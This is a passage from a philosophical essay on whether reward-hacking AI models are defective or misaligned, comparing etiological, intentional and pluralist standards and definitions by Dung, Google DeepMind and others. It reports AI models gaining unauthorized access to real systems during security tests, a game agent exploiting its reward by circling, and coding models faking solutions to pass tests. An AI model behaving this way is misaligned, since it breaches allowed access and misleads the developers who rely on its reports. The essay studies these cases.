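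The history can also show that a fault lies partly outside the model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to a failure of operational security. It also identifies two problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Retraining might fix the problems in the models, but it would not fix a badly configured test environment.

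Biderman and colleagues point out that even the question "which examples caused this?" is ambiguous. It may mean which examples would tend to cause the behaviour if developers shuffled the data and trained again, or which ones caused it in this run. A developer deciding whether to change the training recipe needs to know what would happen in most runs, not just this one.

### Objections to each standard

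The etiological standard has a problem with the honest model that fails to hack, because it counts that model as malfunctioning. A defender can reply that "malfunction" and "proper" are descriptions rather than evaluations, and that nobody has to repair every malfunction. This is a good defence of selected-effects theories as theories of function, but accepting it means giving up the claim that they tell us which models are defective. A defect is a failure to meet the standard by which people *should* judge a model, and no customer should mark a model down for solving problems honestly.

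Intentions can also be vague or conflicting, and people can invent them afterwards. The essay *Reward Function Design* concedes that people's intentions are sometimes confused or contradictory, but points out that an AI waiting for a chance to murder its programmers is still misaligned. A table of stored answers sold to a customer as a sorting program is also clearly defective. Where intentions conflict, the best standard is still the purpose for which the developer offers the model and users rely on it.

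Intentions invented after the fact are a harder problem. A developer whose model turns out to hack could claim that it was only ever a demonstration, and one who wanted to avoid supporting an old model could invent a requirement that it had never met. The remedy is to judge a model by what its developer had told people when they began to rely on it. A later specification may be an excellent reason to replace the model, but it doesn't show that the model was defective all along. This standard leaves some behaviour unjudged, which seems acceptable. If nobody had ever considered stories about poisoned ponds, for example, Olmo's greater willingness to write them was neither a defect nor a success, and its developers were free to decide what they wanted next time.

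Pluralists don't have to treat every function as equally relevant, and the relevant one usually depends on the decision being made. Pluralism looks weakest when it leaves this out, because calling a model defective as a programmer and sound as a test-passer doesn't settle whether a customer should get her money back. A refund depends on what the developer sold, and a release decision depends on what the developer is about to offer. A research group choosing a model in which to study hacking will use yet another function, and it would be wrong to call the model defective for that purpose because it hacks.

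Developers sometimes publish a model's weights without saying what the model is for. A pluralist can't say whether such a model is defective until someone proposes a use for it, and an intentionalist has much the same problem. The etiological standard still gives an answer, but knowing that a hack works as training shaped it to won't help anyone decide whether to download the model.

Pluralism therefore seems right about what "defective" means. When nobody names a function, we should judge a model by the purpose for which it is offered, so the intentional standard will apply in most practical cases. Training history is still important evidence about what a model will do and where its faults began.

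### Whether misalignment needs the concept of malfunction

People who worry about reward hacking usually call the model misaligned rather than broken, and they can define misalignment without mentioning functions. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, gave an early definition of this kind, on which a system is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its designers intended. A system has a goal, in Dung's modest sense, if crediting it with that goal helps people predict, understand or control what it does.

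Dung's main example of reward hacking is an agent that OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The agent scored points by hitting targets along the course, and it found a spot where it could score more by going in circles, crashing into a wall and another boat, than by racing. The circling works as it should on a selected-effects theory, but the agent is misaligned by Dung's definition because its designers wanted it to win races. These two verdicts are compatible, and neither depends on the other.

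The definition does need a way to distinguish wrong goals from lack of ability. A chess program that loses to mediocre players may be trying to win and simply be bad at chess. Dung gives three reasons for thinking that ability is not the problem in cases like *CoastRunners*:

- The behaviour that the designers wanted was no harder than what the system did.
- Less capable systems sometimes behave better, because they can't find the exploit.
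- Language models often do better after a small change in the prompt, so they had the ability all along.

These apply unevenly to the coding model. The second applies well, since a model too weak to recognise the tests would have to make an honest attempt. The third may not apply, because METR found that asking models not to cheat made little difference. The first fails if "what the designers wanted" means a general solution, which is usually much harder to write than a table of answers. But the designers would also have preferred an honest report of failure, which is easier to write than either, so a model that can write "I couldn't solve this" but passes off a fake solution instead has a problem beyond a lack of skill.

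Later definitions also don't rely on the concept of malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts harmful behaviour as misaligned if it happens for reasons that the designers wouldn't endorse and that lie within the system or its training. If a model jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the paper counts this as a mistake, not misalignment. It divides the reasons for misalignment into wrong inputs to training, such as a bad reward function, and flawed beliefs or goals that arise in other ways. Developers can therefore look for the fault without asking what the model's function is.

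All three definitions refer to what designers or developers want, so they have the same problems as the intentional standard. They also leave out failures that people still need a word for. A damaged copy that prints nonsense has no wrong goal. The losing chess program is aligned, but anyone who bought it as a strong opponent has a defective product. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that conflicting goals can't fully explain misbehaviour either, because a model's internal state can change its rate of hacking so much. If a coding model cheats only in certain internal states, its developer may not be able to tell whether its goals are wrong, but can still say that it is defective as a programmer.
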